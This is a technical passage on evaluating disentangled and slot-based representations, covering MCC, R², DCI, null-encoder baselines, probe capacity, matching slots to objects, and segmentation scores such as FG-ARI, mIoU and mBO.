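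The study sampled factor values from a chosen distribution and computed the codes with a formula instead of training models. For example, the codes could be a rescaled copy of each factor or a fixed mixture of all of them. The formula determines what a good metric should report, so any other score comes from the metric and not from a failed training run. Most experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples. The study left out categorical factors and encoders with random outputs, and it did not systematically check how often the same problems occur with trained models.

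The simplest check scored a perfect readout, which contained one rescaled copy of each factor. MCC and R² were about 1 whether the factors were independent, correlated or redundant. The mutual information gap (MIG) was only about 0.8 with independent factors and fell to about 0.2 when the factors had a correlation of 0.99. A perfect readout can therefore get a low MIG because of the test data alone.

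### Correlated factors

In the disc example, code 1 equals the disc's size, while codes 2 and 3 both mix its position $z_2$ with its brightness $z_3$. MCC was 0.87 when the factors were independent. Now suppose that a lamp lights one side of the scene, so that position and brightness have a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$ in the test images. The codes are still the same functions of the factors, but the correlation between position and code 2 rises from 0.8 to

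$$\text{corr}(z_2, c_2) = \frac{0.8 + 0.6\rho}{\sqrt{1 + 0.96\rho}} = \frac{1.34}{1.365} \approx 0.98.$$

Brightness and code 3 have the same correlation, so MCC is now $(1 + 0.98 + 0.98)/3 \approx 0.99$. Editing code 2 would still change both position and brightness, even though the score looks like nearly perfect recovery. Pairing position with code 3 and brightness with code 2 would also give 0.98, so the score hardly depends on which code goes with which factor.

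Joshi and colleagues prove that, for this kind of mixing, MCC approaches 1 as the correlation approaches either 1 or −1. MCC can be lower at correlations in between, and the disc's codes score 0.77 at a correlation of −0.75. The same readout can therefore score anywhere between 0.77 and almost 1, depending on which images the evaluator picks.

Linear R² remains 1 throughout, because the formula that recovers position from codes 2 and 3 works no matter how the factors are correlated. DCI disentanglement stays at 0.59 in this small example with a linear probe, but in Joshi and colleagues' experiments with ten factors, it dropped to nearly zero with even moderate mixing. A score that low makes it hard to distinguish a readout that keeps all the information from one that keeps none. They recommend R² when factors are correlated.

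R² can also be misleadingly high when factors are correlated, though. If a readout had lost the disc's position entirely but kept its brightness, a probe could still explain 81% of the variance in position, since $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Correlation also hides the effect of noise. With the earlier noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each code, the best linear probe now explains 96% of the variance in position, up from 90% with independent factors, even though the codes are no better. But the probe explains only 29% of the variance in the difference between position and brightness, down from 80%, which reveals the loss. When factors are correlated, an evaluator should therefore also score the part of each factor that the others cannot predict.

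Many models trained on correlated data learn the same kind of mixed codes that receive inflated scores. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models on image sets where they controlled the correlation between a pair of factors. In one set, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. Among 180 models trained on a strongly correlated version, even the one with the best DCI score spread both size and angle over two codes. The researchers also prove that a model that generates images from independent codes can match the distribution of such data only if its codes mix the correlated factors. This result applies to variational autoencoders, the models they trained, but not to slot attention or other readouts that don't assume independent codes.

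With a simulator, the evaluator can sample the test factors independently even if they were correlated in the training images. This would return the disc's MCC to 0.87. Träuble and colleagues found from inspecting images that their models handled combinations of factors that were rare in training, though another model might not. Independent test data is therefore usually a better remedy than switching to R², which cannot show whether the codes separate the factors.

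### Redundant and missing factors

Two physical laws link the temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$ of the electrical circuit mentioned earlier:

$$R = R_0\,(1 + \alpha(T - T_0)), \qquad V = IR.$$

Here $R_0$ is the resistance at a reference temperature $T_0$, and $\alpha$ describes how strongly the material's resistance changes with temperature. The effective dimensionality is the number of factors that can vary freely, which equals the number of factors minus the number of independent constraints. For the circuit,

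$$d_{\text{eff}} = d - k = 4 - 2 = 2.$$

Codes for temperature and current are enough to recover the resistance and voltage too, while codes for temperature and resistance lose the current and voltage. A good metric would give a perfect score only to the readout that keeps temperature and current.

Joshi and colleagues started with ten independent factors and removed their codes one at a time. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) stayed at 1 even when nine of the ten codes were missing, because their implementation averaged only over the factors that still had a matching code. Dividing the same total by ten would give 0.1, so evaluators need to know which average their software uses.

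R² fell roughly in proportion to the number of missing factors, so a readout with six of ten independent factors scored about 0.6. When the readout dropped a factor that was the cube of another, R² correctly stayed near 1. But when the dropped factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, R² fell even though no information had been lost.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current metric detects this kind of redundancy. The limitation may lie more in the probe than in R², because the remaining codes fully determine the dropped factor, and a flexible enough probe could learn the relationship from enough data. A linear probe could not, because the product of two independent factors with mean 0 is uncorrelated with either factor.

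Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement approaches 1 when the readout drops factors and copies the rest, yet in their experiment it declined steadily as factors disappeared. The way the software normalises the importances may explain the difference. The proof assumes that a missing factor has almost no importance for any code and so drops out of the average. If the software instead rescales the importances to sum to 1 for each factor, a missing factor counts as much as any other, and its weight goes to codes unrelated to it.

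Redundancy can also lower the score of a perfect readout. If the circuit readout has a clean code for each of the four quantities, a probe can predict resistance from the temperature code as well as from the resistance code. The probe may then divide importance between the two codes, which makes both look mixed. In the experiments, the drop in score shrank as the number of factors grew from 5 to 20, but it did not disappear, and adding samples did not remove it.

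Before scoring, an evaluator should list the known constraints and decide which factors the readout has to recover. In a simulation such as CausalVerse, the program contains these constraints. Scoring each factor separately then shows whether a low average comes from a missing factor or a redundant one.

### More codes than factors

Adding codes can raise DCI disentanglement even when every code still mixes the factors. In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues made every code a linear mixture of the factors, and the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten. A slot that uses 64 numbers to describe five properties of an object has almost 13 codes per factor.

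This is probably because a larger set of mixtures contains some that lie close to a single factor. If five independent factors are mixed in random proportions, the code that best matches a given factor typically has a correlation of 0.69 with it when there are five codes, and 0.90 when there are 50. With 50 codes, a probe that relies on only a few of them can use a different one for each factor, which makes disentanglement look high. MCC rises too, because it includes only the best match for each factor and leaves out the other 45 codes. Editing one of those 45 would still change several factors at once.

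Extra codes can also lower the score of a readout that separates the factors. When each factor had a sine code and a cosine code, the Pearson MCC was about 0.85, although the two codes together determine the factor. When ten codes shared each factor, the MCC fell to about 0.65. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1 in both cases.

The paper's opening summary describes R² as robust to extra codes, but its results table marks R² as failing. The detailed experiments support the table, since R² fell sharply when the codes were curved functions of single factors plus nonlinear mixtures of several factors.

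All the common metrics could distinguish mixed from separate codes in a test with 20 factors and 40 codes, so a few extra codes may do little harm. For larger representations, Joshi and colleagues advise using several metrics and comparing the model with a control that has the same number of codes as factors.

### The score of pure noise

If the codes are random numbers, a good metric should return about 0. MCC returns a higher score because it uses the best match for each factor, and some random codes will match by chance.

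Suppose there are $n$ test images and $m$ random codes. The correlation between one of these codes and a factor is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance that its size exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-nt^2/2}$, so the expected number of codes above $t$ is $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$. The largest correlation lies near the value of $t$ at which this number equals 1:

$$m\,e^{-nt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

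If there are many more codes than factors, every factor can have a match of about $t$, so the average is also close to $t$. With 64 codes and 500 images, the chance level is about 0.13. With 4,096 codes (the width of a language model's features in Joshi and colleagues' example) and 300 images, it is about 0.24.

They also report a much higher MCC of 0.83 for pure noise at $m/n = 0.5$. They do not state how many codes and samples they used, but they list the formula's values as 0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68 for $m/n$ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. These values fit 10 codes with 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples, so the 0.83 seems to come from 10 codes and 20 samples.

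The software may have calculated the MCC of 0.83 on a 20% test split, which would contain just four samples. With four samples of Gaussian noise, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, and the best matching of ten codes to ten factors has an average correlation of about 0.85. Testing on all 20 samples would not explain the score, because the best of ten random codes would then have an average correlation of only about 0.42 with a factor.

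This affects how to read the paper's rule that MCC is unreliable when $m/n$ exceeds 0.1. If the number of codes stayed at 10, the ratio changed only because the number of samples did, and the experiment cannot show that the ratio itself matters. According to the formula, it does not:

| Codes $m$ | Images $n$ | Ratio $m/n$ | Approximate chance level of MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
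| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 4,096 | 300 | 13.7 | 0.24 |

A test with 10 codes and 100 images just meets the rule of at least ten images per code. A test with 64 codes and 500 images breaks the rule but has a lower chance level. Keeping the chance level below 0.1 takes about $200 \ln m$ images, where $m$ is the number of codes. That is roughly 830 images for 64 codes and 1,660 for 4,096 codes, whereas the rule would require 640 and 40,960.

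R² on held-out images stayed near 0 for noise at every size tested, because the chance patterns a probe memorises do not help it predict new images. On the images used to fit it, a linear probe with 64 random codes and 500 images would have an R² of about 0.13. DCI disentanglement was moderately inflated in small samples and settled at about 500 samples. Julka and colleagues point out that an older score, Z-min Variance, is $1/m$ rather than 0 for $m$ random codes, or 0.1 for ten.

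### Which metrics pass

Joshi and colleagues summarise the experiments in a table that also covers T-MEX, a score from *The third pillar of causal analysis?* (2025) that measures how well the codes match a stated model of what each should measure. The entries for the scores discussed so far are:

| Metric | Unaffected by correlated factors | Detects lost factors but accepts redundant ones | Unaffected by extra codes | Near 0 for noise |
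|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (Pearson or Spearman) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| R² | Passes | Partly | Fails | Passes |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly |
| MIG | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly |
| T-MEX | Partly | Fails | Fails | Partly |

R² has the best results, but it passes the correlation test partly because it does not measure separation. A metric that fails a test in the table can still be useful, because an evaluator who runs a simulator can often avoid the cause of the failure by sampling the factors independently and rendering more images.

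### Null encoders

Joshi and colleagues advise computing every metric on a null encoder, a random or constant representation with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples as the real test. If the readout scores 0.40 and the null encoder scores 0.24, most of the readout's score may be due to chance.

Shuffling the readout's codes between images makes a more realistic null encoder than drawing random numbers. Each image receives the codes of another image, which breaks the link with the factors but preserves the spread of each code and the correlations between codes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this approach to correct measures of similarity between networks. The evaluator shuffles many times and chooses a threshold $\tau$ near the top of the resulting scores. Any real score $s$ at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. A simple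 formula with these properties is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.24, an MCC of 0.40 becomes 0.21.

Shuffling single images is valid only if they are interchangeable. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so 1,000 frames from 20 clips contain much less independent evidence than 1,000 separate images. Shuffling the frames one by one would therefore set the threshold too low, which shuffling whole clips avoids.

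An untrained network is a useful control, but its random weights still pass on information from the input. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), probes trained to classify events from nuclear-physics experiments performed far better than a naive classifier, even on the outputs of untrained encoders. For a hybrid model, comparing trained and untrained readouts on the same trained backbone shows how much of a score comes from training the readout and how much from the backbone and the architecture.

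A stricter control fixes part of the readout at random and trains the rest. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, which turn activations into long lists of features, by fixing either the features' directions or their patterns of activity at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When probes could use only a few features, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. They also matched the fully trained autoencoders in a test of editing. Features that training has barely shaped can therefore score well on all three tests.

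In the same study, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the known features in synthetic data while explaining about 71% of the variance. This result supports the earlier argument about reconstruction with evidence from trained models, which Joshi and colleagues' constructed codes cannot provide.

### Raw backbone features

The ResNet18 scores showed why the evaluator should also score the backbone's features, using the same images and probes as for the readout. If the readout has a higher R² than the features it was computed from, the probe probably had trouble using the features, and the readout probably did not add information. A probe can have this trouble when there are too many features for the number of images.

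A wide backbone can look easier to read than a compact readout because a simple probe has more adjustable weights when it receives more codes. Eastwood and colleagues found that autoencoders with 7 codes had an explicitness of 0.71 on the robot-arm photographs, while those with 500 codes had 0.93. To separate the effect of size, the evaluator can also compress the backbone features to the readout's number of codes, for example with principal component analysis, and score the compressed version.

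Another check on separation is to rotate the readout's codes at random. The rotation mixes the codes but loses no information, so the best linear R² stays the same. If MCC and disentanglement barely fall, the original codes had no special relation to the individual factors.

### Probes of several capacities

A strong probe can unmix the variables itself, and the evaluator may then wrongly credit the readout. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that if a probe can approximate any function, a positive result may reflect the probe's power instead of the representation's structure. For example, a large network can learn to find the disc's position from raw pixels, even though no pixel is a position variable.

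Eastwood and colleagues show why a single probe is not enough by comparing noisy copies of the factors with raw images. The noisy copies do well with a linear probe, but the noise limits their score however strong the probe is. Raw images do poorly with a linear probe, but a powerful enough probe can extract the factors from them better than from the noisy copies. A test with only a strong probe would favour the raw images, even though the factors are far easier to read from the noisy copies.

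The evaluator should fit probes ranging from linear to highly flexible to both the readout and the backbone, and plot the scores together. If the readout scores higher with a linear probe but the gap closes as the probes become more flexible, the readout has made existing information easier to use. If the readout scores well only with a highly flexible probe, its score is largely due to the probe. Even a higher score with a linear probe does not show that the readout separates the variables.

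Training a probe on random labels helps measure how much of its accuracy comes from the probe itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, in which the evaluator replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same probe again. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which differs from the selectivity of an edit. If a probe reaches 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and its high accuracy is weak evidence about the representation.

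The random-label control can work on held-out images if all images of the same object share a random label, because a probe that memorises objects can then predict the labels of new images of them. If every image had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new images, and the control score would be at chance however powerful the probe was.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trains probes that use the features of a robot-control model to predict how much of a task remains, with labels that run from 1 at the start to nearly 0 at success. It widens the probe in steps and compares the improvement on true labels with the improvement on shuffled ones. A much larger gain on the true labels would indicate that the features contain information about progress that a simpler probe missed.

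Stronger probes can also rule out the probe as the cause of a low score. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) found that linear probes on frozen DINOv3 features recovered physical quantities less accurately in intense cases than in moderate ones. Replacing the linear probe with a two-layer network or a small transformer did not remove the gap. The study concludes that the frozen features themselves represent the relevant variation poorly.

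## Matching slots to objects and scoring what each slot contains

The scores described so far require a code to keep its meaning from one image to the next, but the order of slots is arbitrary. Slot 3 might describe a cup in one image and a table in the next, so a probe trained on slot 3 alone could score near zero even if every slot described its object perfectly. The evaluator therefore has to match slots to objects before scoring them.

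### Slots with a fixed order

Some models do keep their slots in order. Brady and colleagues trained such models on synthetic data in which every object had three properties and produced its own 20 numbers of the input. They matched slots to objects as follows:

1. For every pair of a slot and an object, fit a probe that predicts the object's properties from that slot alone. The probe is nonlinear, because slot identifiability allows any invertible function within a slot.
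2. Enter each probe's R² in a table with a row for each slot and a column for each object.
3. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total.
4. Apply this matching to new samples and score them.

They chose the matching on 6,000 validation samples and computed the final score on 5,000 others. Suppose the table looks like this:

| | Cup | Plate | Spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
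| Slot 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Slot 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Slot 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Taking the largest entries first would match slot 1 to the cup and slot 2 to the plate, for an average of 0.63. The Hungarian algorithm matches slot 1 to the plate and slot 2 to the cup, for an average of 0.85.

### Slots whose order changes

With slot attention, the evaluator trains a single probe to predict one object's properties from any slot. For each training image, the probe makes a prediction from every slot, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing of predictions and objects with the smallest total error. The evaluator trains the probe on those pairs, then repeats the process with the improved probe.

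Bad early pairings can reinforce themselves, so before each matching Brady and colleagues added noise to the errors, scaled to 10% of the largest error. The usual classification loss also made the matching unstable for categories such as shape. For the matching only, they replaced that loss with the highest predicted probability minus the predicted probability of the true shape.

Because this procedure uses the true properties to choose the pairing, noise can score well. Suppose an image has seven objects that differ in one Gaussian property, and seven slots that contain random Gaussian numbers. The pairing with the smallest error matches the numbers to the property values by rank, largest with largest. Over many images, the paired values have a correlation of about 0.72, and a probe that scales the noise suitably would reach an R² of 0.52. Testing on held-out images does not prevent this,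 because the matching uses their true values too. Matching on several properties at once lowers the score from noise, but the evaluator should still put a null encoder through the same matching.

### Matching by mask or by content

The alternative is to pair each object with the slot whose mask overlaps it most, then train the probe. Chance agreement between properties cannot affect this matching. But the method requires the true masks, and it assumes that the slot whose mask covers an object also contains the information about that object.

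*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) compared the two methods on images of simple 2D shapes. The methods gave the same matching in only 62% of cases and disagreed about at least two slots in the rest. Random matchings of five slots would agree in 0.83% of cases, so masks and contents are clearly related.

*When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) used both matching methods to test DINOSAUR with pretrained features on PASCAL VOC, a set of labelled photographs. A probe identified the object's class 74.3% of the time with content matching and 80.5% with mask matching. The two tests also differed in other ways, such as whether the probe had to predict the object's centre or its bounding box, so the matching method may explain only part of the gap.

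### The slot identifiability score

The R² of the matched slot shows how much the slot reveals about its object. Slot identifiability also requires that the slot reveal nothing about other objects, and Brady and colleagues subtract a second term to check this:

$$S = S_1 - S_2.$$

$S_1$ is the average predictability from the best match, and $S_2$ is the average from the next best match. Both measure predictability with R² for continuous properties, with negative values set to 0, and with accuracy for categorical properties.

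Suppose one model has $S_1 = 0.95$ and $S_2 = 0.05$, and another has $S_1 = 0.90$ and $S_2 = 0.60$. The slots of both models describe their own objects about equally well. But each slot in the second model also reveals much about another object, so its slot identifiability score, $S_1 - S_2$, is only 0.30, compared with 0.90 for the first. A cup detector trained on the second model's cup slot could respond to plates.

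Brady and colleagues define "next best" in two ways. In their main text, it is the score for the other object that a matched slot predicts best, the largest remaining entry in the slot's row. In their appendix, it is the score for the other slot that best predicts an object, the largest remaining entry in the object's column. For the cup, plate and spoon, the row version gives $0.85 - 0.37 = 0.48$ and the column version gives $0.85 - 0.35 = 0.50$.

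The two versions can differ much more when two slots both contain a complete description of the cup. Each slot still describes only one object, so the row version subtracts nothing, while the column version subtracts almost the whole score for the cup. Evaluators can compute both versions from the same table and should state which one they report.

For images, where the matching itself can produce a score, Brady and colleagues also correct for chance. They run the $S_2$ procedure on the true factors, as if a perfect model had produced them, and use the resulting score $c$ to rescale both terms:

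$$S = r(S_1) - \max\big(0,\; r(S_2)\big), \qquad r(x) = \frac{x - c}{1 - c}.$$

If $c$ is 0.10, the two models above score 0.94 and 0.33.

Brady and colleagues applied this score to slot attention and two other designs, on drawn images with two to four objects. Each object had five properties, and each slot had 16 codes. The second term was above zero for all three designs, even in models with a high first term. The researchers suggest that the slots store information about other objects in their spare codes, and that the decoder does not use it. If so, the masks and the reconstructed image would look correct, but any probe or other network that takes the slots as input could still pick up the extra information.

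### Slot MCC

When objects depend on each other, the second term is above zero even for a perfect model. For example, if cups usually match their plates in colour, a slot that contains only the cup also predicts the plate's colour. Brady and colleagues therefore kept only $S_1$ for their experiments with dependent objects. They called it slot MCC, although it is an average R² and not a correlation.

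Without the second term, the two models above score 0.95 and 0.90, so they look nearly equal. If a simulator allows the test objects to be sampled independently, doing so makes the second term usable again. Otherwise, the evaluator can report $S_2$ next to its value for the true properties, so readers can see how much of it comes from the dependence between objects.

*Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name for a different calculation. It matches the slots, fits a linear map with a constant shift between the matched slots, and averages the correlations over all codes. This version allows linear mixing within a slot but not the arbitrary invertible functions that Brady and colleagues allow, and it has no second term. On one synthetic data set, Kori and colleagues report a slot MCC of 0.93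 and an R² of 0.50. Squaring 0.93 gives 0.86, so squaring alone does not explain the gap. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers give their formulas.

### Compositional contrast

Brady and colleagues' theorem requires a decoder in which each pixel depends on at most one slot. Compositional contrast measures how far a decoder $f$ is from this condition:

$$C_{\text{comp}} = \sum_{n}\sum_{k<j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k} \right\rVert \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j} \right\rVert.$$

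Each factor in the product is the strength of pixel $n$'s response to a small change in one slot. A pixel adds nothing to the sum if it responds to one slot with strength 1 and to another with strength 0, but it adds 0.25 if it responds to both with strength 0.5.

The raw contrast depends on the scale of the responses. If every response becomes ten times weaker, the contrast falls a hundredfold, even though each pixel still depends on the same number of slots. To compare trained image models, Brady and colleagues divided each pixel's responses by their average across slots. They then gave less weight to pixels that respond weakly to every slot, such as those in a black background.

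Models with lower contrast and lower reconstruction error generally had higher slot identifiability scores, but the second term on its own had only a weak relationship with the contrast. One would expect this if the decoder doesn't use the extra information, because the contrast depends only on how the decoder uses the slots. Computing the contrast also takes a lot of memory. Kori and colleagues estimate that a network with 500,000 parameters needs at least 125 GB of graphics memory to compute it for 32 images at a time.

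### Mixing between slots and mixing within a slot

A low DCI score for slots may mean that the slots mix different objects, or that each slot mixes the properties of its own object. Only the first violates slot identifiability. Dang-Nhu distinguishes the two cases by summing parts of the importance table before computing the scores.

The full table has a row for every code in every slot and a column for every property of every object. Summing its entries over the codes in each slot and the properties of each object gives a smaller table with a row for each slot and a column for each object. Object-level disentanglement is computed from the rows of this smaller table and is high if each slot represents only one object. Object-level completeness is computed from the columns and is high if each object is represented in only one slot. Summing the full table over slots and objects instead shows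 whether the same code stands for the same property in every slot.

The two discs from the definition of slot identifiability, with positions $p_1, p_2$ and brightnesses $b_1, b_2$, show why the distinction matters:

| Contents of the two slots | Ordinary DCI disentanglement | Object level | Property level |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p_1 + b_1,\; p_1 - b_1)$ and $(p_2 + b_2,\; p_2 - b_2)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
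| $(p_1,\; b_2)$ and $(p_2,\; b_1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary DCI gives a higher score to the model in which no slot describes a single disc. Dang-Nhu proves that perfect scores at both levels imply a perfect ordinary score, but the second row shows that the reverse is false.

*Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020), a paper on learning slots from unlabelled data, pooled importances by slot before Dang-Nhu did. It joined the slots into one long vector and fitted the probe to that, which only works if the slots' order is stable. Dang-Nhu's procedure instead alternates between fitting the probe and putting each image's slots in the order that gives the probe the smallest error.

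A completeness score near 60% can mean that every object is split equally between two slots. With $K$ slots, such a split gives a completeness of $1 - \log_K 2$, which is 57% for five slots and 61% for six. Dang-Nhu mistakenly gives 57% as the value for six. GENESIS, a slot model from 2019, reached 90% for object-level disentanglement on the 2D shapes but only 50% on rendered 3D scenes. GENESIS learned from pixels, so these scores are weak evidence about slot models that use today's pretrained features.

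### Testing composition without slots

A backbone has no slots to match, so none of these scores can compare it directly with the readout on top. Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, propose a test that works for any representation. It uses four rendered scenes. Scene B is scene A with, say, two blue cubes added, and scene D is scene C with the same cubes added in the same places. If objects combine by addition in the representation $z$, both changes shift it by the same amount, and the following loss is zero:

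$$L = \lVert z_B - z_A + z_C - z_D \rVert^2.$$

The score is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the average loss when a random image replaces D. If the loss is 2 and the average loss with a random image is 8, the score is 0.75.

A representation that ignored colour could do well on this test, so every model must first pass a check with near misses. Most of these are versions of D in which an object is missing or has the wrong colour, material, shape or size. Another is an image made by adding and subtracting the pixels of the other three scenes. The real D must fit better than each kind of near miss significantly more than half the time.

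Raw pixels scored 75.5 out of 100 despite strong occlusion in the scenes, while slot attention scored 48.6, partly because it often used two slots for one object. Replacing the duplicates with the average of the other slots raised the score to 60.7. Slot attention also produced slots whose contents varied from scene to scene even though the decoder masked them out completely. Removing those as well raised the score to 77.1, slightly above raw pixels, but required access to the decoder's masks.

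COAT does not test whether a representation keeps objects separate. Xie and colleagues confirmed that a random invertible linear mixture of perfect object descriptions also gets a perfect score. A good COAT score for a backbone therefore shows that adding an object has a consistent effect, but not that any group of codes belongs to that object.

*Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects* (2024) describes another test for models without slots. The evaluator changes one object at a time, records how much each code changes, and trains a linear classifier to identify the object from these changes. The classifier can be perfect even when the objects affect the same codes. For example, changing one object might change code 1 slightly and code 2 greatly, while changing another does the opposite.

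### Too many or too few slots

Matching also becomes harder when the number of slots does not suit the scene. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) tested 225 combinations of training and test slot numbers on rendered scenes that needed about 11 slots. Models trained with far too many slots split objects into parts. Models trained with too few merged some objects and split others. Choosing a better number at test time fixed neither problem. Models trained with about 11 slots worked well with extra slots at test time but not with fewer.

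Zimmermann and colleagues measured masks, not contents, but the definitions of the content scores imply how each should react:

| Fault | $S_1$ | Next object in the same slot | Next slot for the same object | Object-level disentanglement | Object-level completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slots each describe the whole cup | High | Low | High | High | Low |
| Two slots each describe half of the cup | Reduced | Low | Raised | High | Low |
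| One slot describes both cup and plate, and another is empty | Reduced | High | High | Low | High |
| One slot per object, plus an empty slot | High | Low | Low | High | High |

The low completeness in the top row depends on the probe, because a probe that used only one of the copies would give a high value. In the table, $S_1$ does not change when a second slot copies the first, so slot MCC is a poor way to detect duplicates.

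*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) found a split of this kind by training linear probes to predict an agent's actions from each slot separately. One slot contained most of the useful information when there were up to eight slots, but with more than eight, the information was in a closely linked pair, and joining the two slots improved performance. A score based on one-to-one matching would not count what the second slot contributes.

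Chatzisavvas and colleagues repair splits by merging slots whose attention maps overlap heavily. For DINOSAUR on VOC, this raised class accuracy from 74.3% to 77.0% with content matching and from 80.5% to 83.0% with mask matching. The R² for the object's horizontal position rose only from 0.25 to 0.27, so splitting seems to explain little of why these slots predict position poorly.

More slots can also raise content scores without making the slots more useful. Dey and colleagues tested FT-DINO, the DINOSAUR variant with a fine-tuned encoder, on everyday photographs from the COCO data set:

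| Slots | Class accuracy from slots | Class accuracy from averaged DINOv2 features | R² for horizontal position, from slots | Accuracy on questions about which objects are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 49% | 61% | 0.44 | 82.3% |
| 64 | 66% | 75% | 0.65 | 83.7% |
| 144 | 69% | 78% | 0.66 | 83.2% |

The last column shows the accuracy of a language model that received the slots as input. That accuracy hardly changed, while class accuracy from the slots rose by 20 points. Some of that rise is probably real, because seven slots cannot cover every object in a crowded photograph. But 144 slots also give the matching many more candidates for each object. The averaged features used the same masks and improved almost as much, so the rise is not evidence that the slot vectors themselves describe objects better.

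### What recent work on pretrained features reports

Tests of slot contents on pretrained features in 2025 and 2026 mostly report class accuracy and a measure of location after matching slots to objects. The figures can differ widely for the same model, as they do for SPOT, a successor to DINOSAUR that trains a second slot model on the masks of the first. With seven slots on COCO, *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a class accuracy of 67% for SPOT, while *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* (2025) reports 88.7%.

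The higher figure covers only the 5,061 objects that remained after filtering and matching. COCO's standard validation set has about 36,000 labelled objects in 5,000 photographs, so if the test used that set, it left out roughly six objects in seven. Objects that are easy to match are probably also easy to classify, so class accuracy should be reported with the number of matched objects. *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* does provide that number.

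None of these tests subtracts what a slot reveals about other objects, so they correspond to $S_1$ alone. Kori and colleagues applied their method, which comes with an identifiability theorem, to DINO features on VOC, but reported only mask overlap there.

The missing term matters more on pretrained features than on pixels because patch features can depend on the whole image. A slot with a tight mask around a keyboard may therefore also describe the mouse beside it. But keyboards and mice tend to appear together in everyday photographs, so a probe could guess the mouse from a slot that contained only the keyboard. To separate these explanations, an evaluator can train one probe to predict the second object from the slot and another to predict it from the first object's true label and position. If the slot probe does clearly better, the slot contains information about the second object that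 the label and position don't provide. Some of that information may still come from the first object's appearance. Testing on rendered scenes with independently sampled objects would rule this out.

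## What segmentation scores show and what they miss

Most papers on slots report a segmentation score, which measures how well the slots' masks match the true outlines of the objects. The score doesn't require the objects' true positions or colours, so it can be used on ordinary photographs, and anyone can check a mask by eye. But a mask only shows where a slot is active, and an evaluator also needs to know what the slot's numbers represent.

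### FG-ARI, mIoU and mBO

The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) discards the background and treats the masks as a way of grouping the remaining pixels. Of all $T$ pairs of object pixels, let $A$ be the number in the same true object, $B$ the number in the same slot, and $S$ the number in both the same object and the same slot. Then

$$\text{FG-ARI} = \frac{S - AB/T}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - AB/T}.$$

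The term $AB/T$ is the average value $S$ would have if the pixels were shuffled at random between slots of the same sizes. A perfect grouping therefore scores 1 and a random one about 0.

The other two scores use intersection over union (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together. For $M$ true masks $G_i$ and predicted masks $P_j$,

$$\text{mBO} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_j \text{IoU}(G_i, P_j), \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{M}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{IoU}(G_i, P_{\pi(i)}).$$

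Mean best overlap (mBO) matches each object to its best mask, even if another object is matched to the same one. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) matches each object to a different mask. Papers often multiply all three scores by 100.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and a cup and a plate cover 500 each. Every prediction below has an obvious defect, but at least one score rewards it:

| Prediction | FG-ARI | mIoU | mBO |
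|---|---|---|---|
| Two slots cut the image into halves, with one object in each half | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One slot outlines both objects exactly, and the others cover background | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Each object is split 80/20 between two slots | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each object has an exact mask, and five slots divide the background | 1 | 1 | 1 |

FG-ARI gives the halved image a perfect score because it excludes the 4,500 background pixels in each mask. When one slot covers both objects, mBO counts its mask twice. When two slots split an object, mIoU and mBO use the larger piece and ignore the other. None of the scores penalises a divided background, although the adjusted Rand index (ARI) over the whole image would be only 0.09. Dividing the background may be harmless if the evaluator cares only about the objects.

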